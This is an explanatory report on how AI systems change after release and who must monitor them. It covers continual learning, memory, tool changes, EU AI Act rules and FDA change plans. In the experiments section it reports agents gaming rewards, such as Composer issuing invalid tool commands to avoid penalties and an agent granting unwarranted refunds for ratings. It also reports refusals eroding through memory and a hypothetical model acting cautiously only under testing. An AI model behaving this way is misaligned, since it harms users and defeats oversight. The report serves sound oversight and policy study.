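# Duties of AI developers and deployers when systems change after release: monitoring, adaptation logs and intervention thresholds

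## How AI systems change after release, and who is responsible for them

An AI system, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or software that reads medical scans, rarely stays the same after release. The company that built it may swap in a newer model, the system may accumulate notes about its users, or an administrator may connect it to a new database. A few systems keep learning from their users and change slightly every few hours. Any of these changes can alter what the system does, and all of them happen after the tests used to decide whether to release it. Someone therefore has to monitor the system, record changes and, at some point, intervene. Some rules about who must do this and when are already law, some have been passed but do not yet apply, and many are only company promises or academic proposals. All of them depend on the kind of change and who was in a position to notice it.

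### Train, freeze, test, release

A large language model, the type of AI behind most chatbots, consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each unit in a network acts on the others. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces useful output. The developer, the organisation that builds and releases a model or system (the "provider" in EU law), then stops adjusting the weights, tests the model and puts it into service. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) gives the order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Once the weights are frozen, nothing a user types can change them. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job, for example, has no effect on them, as the news site Transformer explained in *Teaching AI to learn*.

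*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, models a system's answer to an input x as a draw from a probability distribution p(· | z, x), where z is the system's internal state, including its weights, its stored memories, the earlier turns of the conversation and anything else it carries forward. A frozen system has the same state, z₀, at every moment and for every user. A test estimates p(· | z₀, x) for a sample of inputs. The estimate may be poor, since no test covers every input, but it describes the system people will use. Once z changes from z₀, the test result describes a system that nobody is using any more. If z depends on the user, one released product becomes thousands of slightly different ones, none of which was tested.

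### Five kinds of change

Adaptation means any lasting change to a system after release, whether in its weights, memory, tools, instructions or the workflow around it. Some of these changes are much easier to undo than others.

The most familiar kind of change is a new version. A developer collects feedback, trains new weights away from its users, tests them and replaces the old ones. Most companies do this every few months under a new name, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025). The old weights are still saved, so a rollback, or return to an earlier saved version, is fairly simple. The developer has to repeat its tests for each new version, but it knows exactly when they are needed.

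Continual learning here means adaptation in which the weights keep updating from use, as the Oxford Initiative uses the term. Pacchiardi and colleagues also include memory. Jain describes how Cursor, a code editor company, trains Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains it on whether programmers accept the suggestions. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25 and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so training pushes the model to make suggestions only when p exceeds 25%. The actual formula also accounts for the size of the suggestion, among other things, but the signal still comes from what users accept. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a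 28% higher acceptance rate.

A company can undo a model's continual learning by restoring weights it saved earlier, but the model then loses everything useful it has learned since. The company cannot reliably remove one bad habit and leave the rest, because a network spreads what it learns across its weights. For the same reason, new learning can overwrite old, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The training that taught a model to refuse dangerous requests is stored in those same weights without protection, and experiments have measured how it can erode. One compromise is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable layers on top of a frozen base model. Removing the layers restores the base model, but the method works only for fairly small updates.

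A system with memory writes notes to an outside store and reads them back in later conversations, without changing its weights. This is now a standard feature. OpenAI's ChatGPT remembers details about its users, and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback, as Hornstein reported in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*. The models that Meta released in October 2026 came with a feature the company calls Active Memory, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta unveils Muse Wonder AI models for complex professional tasks*. A stored document is the easiest thing to remove, since someone can just delete it. However, Pacchiardi and colleagues observe that stored content biases what a system retrieves later and can reinforce itself, so a late deletion may leave behind other notes that the document helped shape.

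A system can also gain tools or new instructions while the model inside it stays the same. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the resulting improvement "systems gain". Their main example is Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which joins a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and which became the first system of its type to discover a zero-day (a previously unknown software flaw). More computing time can have a similar effect. With a new technique for using it, a small open model called Qwen3-4B performed on par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. An administrator can withdraw a tool quickly, but this doesn't undo what the system did with it, and nobody can recall the method for building a good set-up once it is public.

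The last kind of change happens when a supplier replaces the underlying model. Many products send each request to a model that runs on another company's servers. If that company replaces the model, the product changes even though its maker hasn't touched it. The Oxford Initiative complains that outsiders get little information about how often the large companies update their models. A customer can return to the older model only while the supplier keeps it running. A company that holds its own copy of the weights doesn't depend on the supplier for this.

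### Capability, propensity and the CodeBot example

A system's capabilities are what it can do when pushed, and its propensities are what it tends to do in ordinary use. For example, a system may have the capability to plan a chemical synthesis but a propensity to refuse requests for one. The two need different tests, because a capability test uses good prompts and tools to get the most out of the system, while a propensity test has to resemble the requests the system will really get. A change after release can alter a system's capabilities without altering its propensities, or the reverse.

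The Oxford Initiative illustrates both changing at once with a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights update whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion.

Over six months, security researchers among CodeBot's users discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons. CodeBot learns from these conversations and becomes more knowledgeable about how to exploit vulnerabilities, though nobody intended this. This gradual departure from the baseline (the tested version) is called drift, in this case in capability.

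Refusals can also erode when users object to them. A user might say, for example, that they are a security professional who needs the code for penetration testing. Most people who object are telling the truth, or are annoyed programmers who want to get on with their work. If updates favour whatever satisfies users, CodeBot learns that objections usually come from legitimate users, and over thousands of conversations it gives way more readily. The problem is arguably worse than the Oxford essay suggests, because a criminal who gets working malware is also satisfied, while the third parties who are harmed never rate the conversation. The feedback therefore contains nothing to counteract the change.

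The two drifts compound, since after six months CodeBot has more information about attacks and declines fewer requests for them. The essay also describes a third possibility, the worst for anyone monitoring such a system. CodeBot might come to respond more cautiously to formal, systematic questions like those testers ask, so evaluators who repeated the original tests would get the original answers.

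CodeBot is a thought experiment. Its refusals erode on the assumption that the developer rewards user satisfaction and does nothing to compensate. Developers can mix old training material with new to limit forgetting, and they can retest between updates. The example therefore shows that learning from use can undo safety training without an attacker or a decision by the developer, but it doesn't show how quickly this would happen.

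### What each party can see and change

The four relevant parties are the developer; the downstream developer, an organisation that modifies another's model or builds a product on it; the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as a hospital or an employer; and the user, the person who interacts with the system. The table gives the usual position, but contracts and technical set-ups vary.

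| Party | What it can change | What it can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, safety training, and whether and how the model may learn after release | The model's internals and training data; use on its own servers, but little of what others build or of copies that run elsewhere |
| Downstream developer | Instructions, tools, memory and choice of base model; the weights too, if it holds them | Its own product's logs and test results; seldom how the base model was trained |
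| Deployer | Which tasks, staff, data and permissions the system gets, and whether to go on using it | Results in its own work, including errors and complaints; a change of version only if the supplier announces it |
| User | Requests, corrections and often stored memories; indirectly the weights, where the system learns from use | Their own conversations |

One company can hold two of these positions. Cursor's coding agent Composer 2.5 began as Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor trained the model further on a large body of code. Cursor is therefore a downstream developer in relation to Moonshot, and the developer in relation to a bank whose programmers use Composer. Moonshot has no control over later changes to Composer.

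In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025), a law professor at Georgetown, describes a case in which a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance trade, and an insurance agent who uses the product for some time unintentionally teaches it to discriminate illegally against clients. The agent caused the change but is the person least able to detect it. The software company chose to adapt a general tool to a sector with its own risks. The developer understands the model best, but the model it released did not discriminate. Wilf-Townsend leaves the question of liability open. The agent's employer, the deployer, also matters because it probably has the records needed to expose the problem, which show which clients received which offers.

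At present, the people who know most about models also control them, which makes the big AI companies a convenient target for regulation. The case raises a general worry that if models learn from use, some control will pass to users, most of whom cannot run tests. Goemans and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, reach a similar conclusion even for models that do not learn from use, because developers cannot predict everything that others will build around their models. How far control shifts depends a lot on where the learning happens. A company that retrains one central model on everybody's feedback keeps control of the process, which it would not if each user had a private copy on a laptop.

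### Learning from use in products by late 2026

In December 2025, Wilf-Townsend wrote that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself from everyday use. The closest example was Cursor's Tab, which was updated several times a day but is a narrow product that predicts edits.

The main development since then also comes from Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company extended the method to Composer, which reads files, runs commands and writes code at a user's request. In a cycle of about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from conversations with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. In a trial on live users, Composer's edits remained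 in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

Unlike CodeBot, Cursor still freezes and tests every version, and has only shortened the time between versions from months to hours. That makes it important which earlier version each new one is compared with. At one version every five hours, a product goes through up to 144 versions in 30 days. If each were 0.1 percentage points less likely than the last to refuse a dangerous request, most tests would miss the difference. A developer that compared each version only with its predecessor would pass all 144, and the refusal rate would fall by about 14 points.

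Jackson and colleagues also report two unwanted habits that Composer learned from live use. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool commands, so these never counted against the model, and Composer began to issue them deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Cursor caught this second habit through monitoring and changed the reward. Neither habit was dangerous, but they are better evidence than CodeBot that learning in service produces behaviour nobody planned, because they happened in a commercial product and the company that sells it reported them.

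Other firms sell the method to businesses. Trajectory, a start-up founded by former Google DeepMind and Apple researchers, retrains open models on the failures of its customers' products. One early customer was Decagon, which makes customer-service assistants. The system trains on conversations that the AI had to hand over to a human, according to Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026). By November 2026 the legal AI company Harvey and the finance company Rogo were also using the platform, and Trajectory was opening it to the public, as UA.News reported in *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*. Customers decide which data goes into training, and each update has to pass their own tests and approval before it reaches users, according to AI Engineer's profile *Trajectory*. Downstream developers such as Harvey therefore have more direct control over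 updates than a law firm that buys the finished product.

The evidence is weaker for some other products. Radical Ventures, an investor in the AI company Writer, describes Writer's models as periodically updating their weights with recent learning. Noeri's *The plural of intelligence*, a marketing page, offers companies specialised AIs that "keep learning from real work". Claims like these are fairly good evidence of what businesses can now buy, but poor evidence of how well the products work.

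The big general-purpose assistants still seem to adapt through memory and tools rather than through changes to their weights. In May 2026 Pacchiardi and colleagues still classed weight changes after release as a matter of research, and in June Goemans and colleagues called the current generation of language models largely static because of catastrophic forgetting. No release since then appears to have changed that. Research has gone further. In November 2026 a team led from the University of Illinois gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to graded answers on practice maths problems, but no training tools. Its best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, as The Rio Times reported in *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Each session began again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and three smaller versions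 of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them. The researchers want a person to approve every model produced this way.

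## What experiments show about systems that learn in use

Cursor discovered Composer's two unwanted habits while running a commercial product. Researchers also look for such changes in experiments. They test the safety of an agent (a language model that can act, for example by running code or clicking through websites), let it improve itself and test it again. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest set of these tests. It uses the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes in an unintended direction and leads to undesirable or harmful behaviour.

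Researchers examined four things that an agent can change about itself: its weights, its memory, its tools and its workflow (the steps it follows to produce an answer). For weights, memory and workflow, they measured the same system before and after the change. Each system got better at its work and refused fewer harmful requests.

| What changed | System | Tasks solved, before → after | Malware requests refused, before → after |
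|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute Zero, using a Qwen2.5 coding model with 7 billion weights | 54.0% → 72.6% (maths problems) | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Memory | SE-Agent, using Qwen3-Coder with 480 billion weights | 46.0% → 60.0% (software problems) | 99.4% → 54.4% |
| Workflow | AFlow, using Qwen2.5 with 72 billion weights | 81.6% → 93.3% (programming exercises) | 36.3% → 5.6% |

Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The refusal figures come from RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 instructions to write viruses, spyware and other malicious code. Another model grades each reply from 0 (a clear refusal) to 10 (fully malicious code).

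### Retraining on harmless exercises

In Absolute Zero, one model invents coding exercises and then solves them. A program checks the solutions, and the model's weights update according to the results. Shao and colleagues tested four versions with 7 or 14 billion weights, and all four became less safe on every benchmark they tried. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. However, the models were already fairly unsafe before any self-training. They gave unsafe answers to about a third of the HarmBench requests, and the two coding models refused fewer than a third of the malware instructions they were given.

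To see how the decline unfolds, the researchers reran the training for 200 steps on two of the smaller models and repeated HarmBench every 10 steps. The decline was fairly steady, without a sudden drop. This resembles the calculation for Composer's 144 versions, in which no single update looks bad.

The exercises contained nothing harmful. To find the cause, Shao and colleagues collected the correctly solved ones and trained the original coding model to imitate them, which is ordinary fine-tuning, with no trial and error. The share of safe answers fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, whereas after self-training it had fallen only to 63.5%. They concluded that training a model to get better at a task probably makes it less safe, whatever data is used. If so, the result also matters to a downstream developer that fine-tunes a model once on its own harmless documents and never lets it learn from use.

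SEAgent, a system that operates a computer through its screen, sets itself harder tasks based on its recent failures. It became far more competent, and its completion rate on code editor tasks, for example, rose from 13.0% to 40.5%. Across 140 risky situations, the share in which it carried out an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. In one case, the later version inserted a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, which the original version had declined to do. Some of the rise may be due to competence, since an agent that finishes more tasks also finishes more harmful ones. But unsafe intentions, which the researchers scored separately, also became more common in most categories. Unsafe actions on "prove you are human" tests fell from 44.4% to 12.5%. With 140 cases spread across ten categories, there are too few in each to conclude much about any single category.

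### Memory alone can weaken refusals

The most striking result involves no training. SE-Agent solves software problems and writes down the strategies that worked. After it had done three rounds on 50 problems, Shao and colleagues gave its notes to the same model, with unchanged weights, along with the 160 malware instructions. The model refused 159 of the instructions without the notes and 87 with them, while the number it fulfilled rose from 1 to 33. The other 40 replies given with the notes were neither refusals nor successes, a group that can include irrelevant or unfinished code.

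The paper reports this as a 45% reduction in the refusal rate. The rate fell by 45 percentage points, which is also a relative fall of about 45% because it started so close to 100%. The distinction between relative and percentage-point falls matters more for the workflow result, where the reported 84.6% reduction is a fall of 30.7 points.

Some of the fall in refusals may come from a change in the model's standing instruction, which encouraged it to finish the job. The instruction originally said only that the model was a helpful coding assistant, but the later version also told it to use its strategies and memories "to help you complete the current task". Shao and colleagues compared only these two conditions, so the share due to the notes themselves is unknown. Their other results suggest that the set-up matters a good deal. Before any learning, Qwen2.5-72B refused 46.3% of the malware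 instructions in one experiment and 36.3% in another.

A second memory experiment tested judgement in customer-facing work. The researchers wrote 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model six invented past interactions, three successful and three failed, followed by a new request. The histories rewarded the wrong behaviour. In one medical case, past users had given high ratings to reassurance and terrible ratings to advice to go to an emergency room, because their symptoms had turned out to be harmless. The new user had been shot in the chest. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended rest, water and deep breathing, on the grounds that emergency advice had a 1% success rate.

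The table shows how many replies a judging model marked as unsafe in one of three runs. Human judges disagreed with it on at most two of the 40 cases for any model.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Total of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
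| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |

With an empty memory, no model gave an unsafe reply to any case. Shao and colleagues write that leading models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went wrong in more than 60% of cases. In this run that holds for the three together (76 of 120), but only Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded 60% on its own. They also suggest that models take more care when the stakes are high. Claude Sonnet 4 did tell the gunshot victim to call emergency services, and said that safety had to override the ratings. Across all seven models, this explanation fits finance (22 unsafe replies out of 70) much better than medicine (50 out of 70, compared with 56 in sales).

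These histories were extreme by design, and the instructions defined a successful interaction as one that earned a satisfaction score of 90 or more. The test therefore measures how models respond to a badly skewed memory, not how often a memory becomes skewed. In a smaller experiment on this second question, a customer-service agent dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds and built its memory from scratch. It behaved steadily until about round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before that, according to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. One agent is too small a sample to establish a typical pattern, but the case shows how a single event can change behaviour that had passed several earlier checks.

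### Tools and workflows

Shao and colleagues tested tool reuse by giving agents 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first unpacked an ordinary archive file and could save its code as a reusable tool. It then had to unpack an archive that might contain a file designed to write outside its folder. Eight models behaved unsafely on 56% to 76% of the second tasks, averaging 65.5%. Sometimes the saved tool was vulnerable, and sometimes it was sound but the agent left out a check when using it. The study did not compare these agents with ones that wrote fresh code each time, so it shows that agents reuse insecure code but not that reuse made them less secure.

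One of the hand-written cases shows more clearly than the averages how a tool that works as intended can be safe for one job and destructive in another. An agent built a tool that makes two folders identical, which was what the user wanted for a test system. Later a user asked it to update one settings file in a live system, and the agent chose the same tool, which would have deleted all the other settings there. The tool had not changed between the two jobs.

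Agents can also adopt tools from the internet. The researchers made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular open-source projects, then asked six models to package them as tools. The best model refused 27 samples, and GPT-4o refused one.

In the workflow test, AFlow searched through 20 rounds of possible workflows for the one that solved the most programming exercises. The winning workflow was harmless in itself. It wrote three answers and chose the best. When asked for a program to send spam from hijacked computers, it wrote two answers that only printed messages pretending to contact the controlling server and a third that connected to the server and accepted commands. The selection step chose the third as the most complete.

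A rough calculation suggests that having three attempts could account for most of the drop in refusals. If each attempt refused independently 36.3% of the time, and the selection step always preferred code to a refusal, all three would refuse in 0.363³, or 4.8%, of cases, close to the measured 5.6%. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests provoke refusals more reliably than others, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, a developer could weaken a system's refusals by adding attempts and selecting among them, without making the model any more willing to help with malware.

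### Repeated tests in 2026

The main evidence that the memory effect is real comes from a different team, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let seven models with frozen weights build up memories from harmless tasks only, either browsing the web or doing chores in a simulated household, and then gave the agents harmful tasks from three benchmarks. The share of harmful tasks that the agents carried out rose in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark, by between 1.8 and 14 percentage points. On a test of harmful browser tasks, it rose from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o.

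Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a longer prompt alone could distract a model from its safety training. They removed the memories and padded the instructions to the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful browser tasks, compared with 37% originally and 51% with a memory that kept growing. This indicates that length doesn't explain the increase, but the control doesn't reproduce the "complete the current task" wording that makes the earlier study hard to interpret.

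They then read the cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most, the agent applied notes about how to do something, such as a routine for opening, moving or lighting an object, to a request it should have declined. But in between 18% and 39% of the cases in the household tests, the notes corrected the format of the agent's output, so that it could finish a harmful task it had previously failed to complete. Counting this gain in capability as a loss of caution makes the change in propensity look larger than it was.

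*TAME* (2026) proposes that harmless notes have this effect because memory systems usually keep whatever led to success at a task, so shortcuts that work accumulate even if they are untrustworthy. A correct refusal would rarely enter such a memory, because it completes no task. The paper formally defines misevolution as performance improving while the expected trustworthiness score falls below a set minimum, τ. *MemEvoBench* (2026) reports that attacks succeed substantially less often when researchers remove the memory, and that models remain vulnerable to contaminated memories and biased feedback under a more realistic memory system. Its main tests start from a memory that the researchers constructed, so they have the same limits as the 40 cases.

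The timing of the decline in safety differed between experiments. Self-training reduced safety gradually, while the customer-service agent failed suddenly after about 60 rounds. In Zhao and colleagues' tests with a growing memory, most of the decline came early, and no model returned to its original level. In longer runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining. An organisation that tested only at launch and after a year would not catch any of these changes promptly, and the right testing interval for one kind of system might be wrong for another.

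### What cheap repairs recovered

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each kind of change, with partial success. For memory, they instructed the model to treat its notes as reference only and decide independently. Refusals of malware requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering 12.5 of the 45 points lost, and the agent still solved 60% of its software problems. The same kind of instruction cut unsafe replies in the 40 cases from an average of 71.8% to 51.4%. For the workflow, they added an instruction to the selection step to avoid harmful answers, and refusals rose from 5.6% to 13.1%, recovering about a quarter of the loss.

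Retraining reversed a larger share of the decline in safety, but the decline was smaller. Training one evolved model on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour raised its share of safe answers on HarmBench from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64.0% before it evolved. Retraining needs outside data and human involvement, which makes a self-improving system less appealing.

The largest gain came from telling models to check downloaded projects for dangers. Refusals rose from 7.28% to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.70% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though a weaker model improved much less. Every sample contained malicious code, so the test didn't measure how often the same instruction would make a model reject harmless projects.

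When Zhao and colleagues let their agents remember refusals as well as completed tasks, the agents carried out fewer harmful requests but also began refusing harmless ones. A company that adds refusals to its agent's memory would therefore have to test for both errors.

### From benchmark scores to harm

A refusal rate on 160 malware instructions measures how a system responds when somebody asks for malware. Estimating harm also requires knowing how often people ask, what they do with the result and what other safeguards stand in the way. Suppose a coding service receives a million requests a day, and one in 10,000 asks for malware. At SE-Agent's measured rates, fulfilled malware requests would rise from fewer than one a day to about 21. If only one request in ten million asked for malware, the same drop in refusals would lead to about one fulfilled request every seven weeks. None of the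 experiments measured how often people ask for malware, and none included the filters and account checks that a company might run alongside its model.

The studies also mostly used models from 2024 and 2025, and some of the worst results come from small models or models with initially weak refusals. GPT-5's total in the 40 cases was the lowest, which gives some reason to hope that newer models resist bad memories better. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with the lowest rate of harmful browser tasks in Zhao and colleagues' study, and its rate still rose by about a third. Nobody has yet published these safety tests on the strongest models of late 2026.

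Observations of real products over time are mostly missing. The simulated customers in these experiments are language models following a script, and in one script in Shao and colleagues' appendix, the customer is told to give a high score only if a sales agent lies. Real users are more varied, and many complain about bad service even when it is generous. Cursor's account of Composer comes from real use, but the company is describing its own product. Evidence on robots is also limited. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, found that most humanoid robots still run on frozen models after release and that no benchmark exists for ones that keep changing.

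### Capability gains after release

The same kinds of adaptation also make systems more capable, which is why companies want them. How much depends heavily on the method.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that trains a model to write its own training material. The model reads a passage and lists its implications. The system trains a copy of the model on that list, then tests the copy with questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. The copy's accuracy serves as a reward, so over many repetitions the model learns to write more effective material. Accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, and the model's material worked better than material from the larger GPT-4.1.

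In a second experiment, a model with about a billion weights chose how to train itself on visual puzzles. Its choices led to a correct answer in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5%), compared with 20% before it had learned to choose and 0% with no training on the puzzle. The test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because a model of this size could solve them with the right settings. A method designed by people did better.

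Attempts to give the model more freedom have had mixed results. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let a model with 8 billion weights write its own instructions for producing training material. Its best score was 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for the best human-written instruction, and the instructions it wrote soon became nearly identical. In both studies each test applies an update to a fresh copy of the model, so the gains show that a model can learn a passage but not that it can go on learning for months without forgetting.

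Learning through memory is closer to what businesses can use now. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested it on 97 simulated banking requests, in which an agent must find the right rules among about 700 policy documents. The model's weights stayed frozen, but after each conversation the agent wrote a short rule for future use, such as what to do in a given situation. When told only whether it had succeeded, the open model Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often as without memory. When it also received the correct solution after each failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often. With corrections, the newer Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

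All three authors work for a company that sells the memory system, although they have released their data and test software. A bigger problem is that each request came up four times while the memory remained active. An agent that failed and then received the solution could use it when the same request returned, so part of the gain is recall of known answers. A bank might see a similar benefit if its customers keep asking the same things, but would probably see less if their requests were more varied.

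In a further test, each model read the notes that the other had written. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22.4 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 6.6. Notes can therefore transfer a capability from one model to another, even after the model that wrote them has been replaced. A deployer that replaces its model but keeps the notes has not returned to the tested system.

*Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) reported less impressive results from a comparison of more than ten memory methods on Gemini and Claude models. On single-question tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best method raised the average score from 0.54 to 0.59. Agent Workflow Memory, which Zhao and colleagues used in some of their safety tests, lowered it to 0.48. The two studies used different tasks, so their findings can't be compared directly, but memory may sometimes make a product less safe without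 improving its performance.

Capability can also rise without learning. Goemans and colleagues call such improvements "non-model gains" and include those from tools and extra computing time. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Goemans and colleagues add "asset gain", which comes from something the original testers did not have, such as a government's list of undisclosed software flaws. They cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. Testers without access to such assets can't measure the gain in advance.

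Critics can object that the underlying model still sets the limit, and many of the impressive demonstrations did use models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept this, and also that most products built on top of models don't extend what AI can do. They argue that cheaper methods still let more people reach a given level of capability, even if the highest level stays the same. The highest level often doesn't matter to a deployer. The bank in Tablan and colleagues' simulation, for example, would have an agent that completes requests it failed when the bank first tested it, without anyone releasing a new model.

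## When a changed system counts as a new one

If a bank tests an agent in January and lets it collect notes until June, someone has to decide whether the January results still apply. Requiring a new assessment after every change would mean one every five hours for Cursor, while never requiring one would let a single round of tests cover a product for as long as it was sold. Other duties also depend on which changes make a system count as new. Monitors need to know which version to compare the system with, record keepers need to know which changes required approval, and regulators need to know which company is responsible for a system that two companies have altered.

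The EU's AI Act and American medical device rules both let a developer describe in advance the changes it expects to make. The first assessment covers those changes, and a change outside the description may need a new assessment. American device makers already work under such plans. The EU's version covers many more products, but it will not apply to hiring tools, for example, until December 2027.

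### The EU definition of substantial modification

The AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI that serves a safety function in certain regulated products. Before selling such a system, a developer must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the same customer keeps using the system (European Commission, *Article 43*).

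Article 3(23), in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines the term through four conditions, and a change must meet all of them.

A system can count as new only if it has changed. New weights are clearly a change, but it is harder to say whether a hospital changes the system when it stops having a doctor check each result. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) lists changes to human oversight among those that may affect compliance, alongside changes to the model, its tools and its safeguards. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies such as Apple and Microsoft.

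The change must also come after the system goes on the market or into service. Developers often test new versions on some existing users, as Cursor did with Composer. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE points out that a trial inside a live product could count either as research on the new version or as the release of a modified system. The Act allows regulated real-world trials of high-risk systems, with a testing plan, registration and the consent of participants.

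A changed system counts as a new one only if the developer did not foresee or plan the change in its initial conformity assessment. This gives developers a good deal of control, since they write the assessment and can decide which changes to include.

Finally, the change must either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the intended purpose for which the developer assessed the system. On a literal reading, an update that improves accuracy could qualify, because the effect need not be negative. *Recital 128*, which is explanatory text, is broader because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. A developer following the recital would reassess the system whenever it had reason to suspect an effect, while one following the article could first test whether there was one. Recitals help to interpret EU law but do not override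 its articles, so following the article is probably the safer legal reading, though it depends on the developer running the right tests.

The intended purpose is the use the developer intends for the system, including its context and conditions, as described in the instructions, technical documentation and sales materials. A carelessly worded brochure can therefore widen the purpose the developer has to assess.

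CERRE cites the Commission's Blue Guide, a general handbook on EU product rules, under which a manufacturer reassessing a modified product does not have to repeat tests on aspects the modification doesn't affect. This exemption is less useful for a neural network than for a machine, because retraining can change behaviour that nobody meant to change, as it did with Absolute Zero's refusals.

### Learning that the developer planned

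Article 43(4) makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the developer had already determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Under Recital 128, the assessment must also have covered them.

Because the exception includes the words "and its performance", a developer has to set out both that its model will learn from customers every week and how this will affect the system's performance. CERRE reads the exception as covering only changes that stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. If CodeBot's developer had planned only for better code suggestions, the erosion of its refusals would fall outside the exception, even though it came from the same updates.

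The exception may also cover memory. Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits an agent that writes notes and follows them, even though its weights stay frozen. A developer relying on this reading would have to anticipate the notes' possible effects, including side effects like the weakened refusals and unwarranted refunds in Shao and colleagues' experiments.

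Developers cannot predict such results in detail, but they can set limits, test each new version against them and hold back any that fail. The exception therefore suits a company that trains one central model and checks every version before release, as Cursor does. It is much less suited to a system that changes separately for each user, because no one has a chance to test each copy before somebody relies on it.

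### Change plans for American medical devices

To change a medical device that has gone through the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) full approval process, the maker generally has to submit a further application, called a supplement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the maker doesn't need a supplement if the device remains safe and effective and the change is consistent with a "predetermined change control plan", which the FDA reviews together with the original application.

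The current advice on writing one is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which recommends three parts. The names come from the version that the FDA issued in December 2024:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, including how it will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate performance and release updates.
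- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and describes how the maker will reduce the risks.

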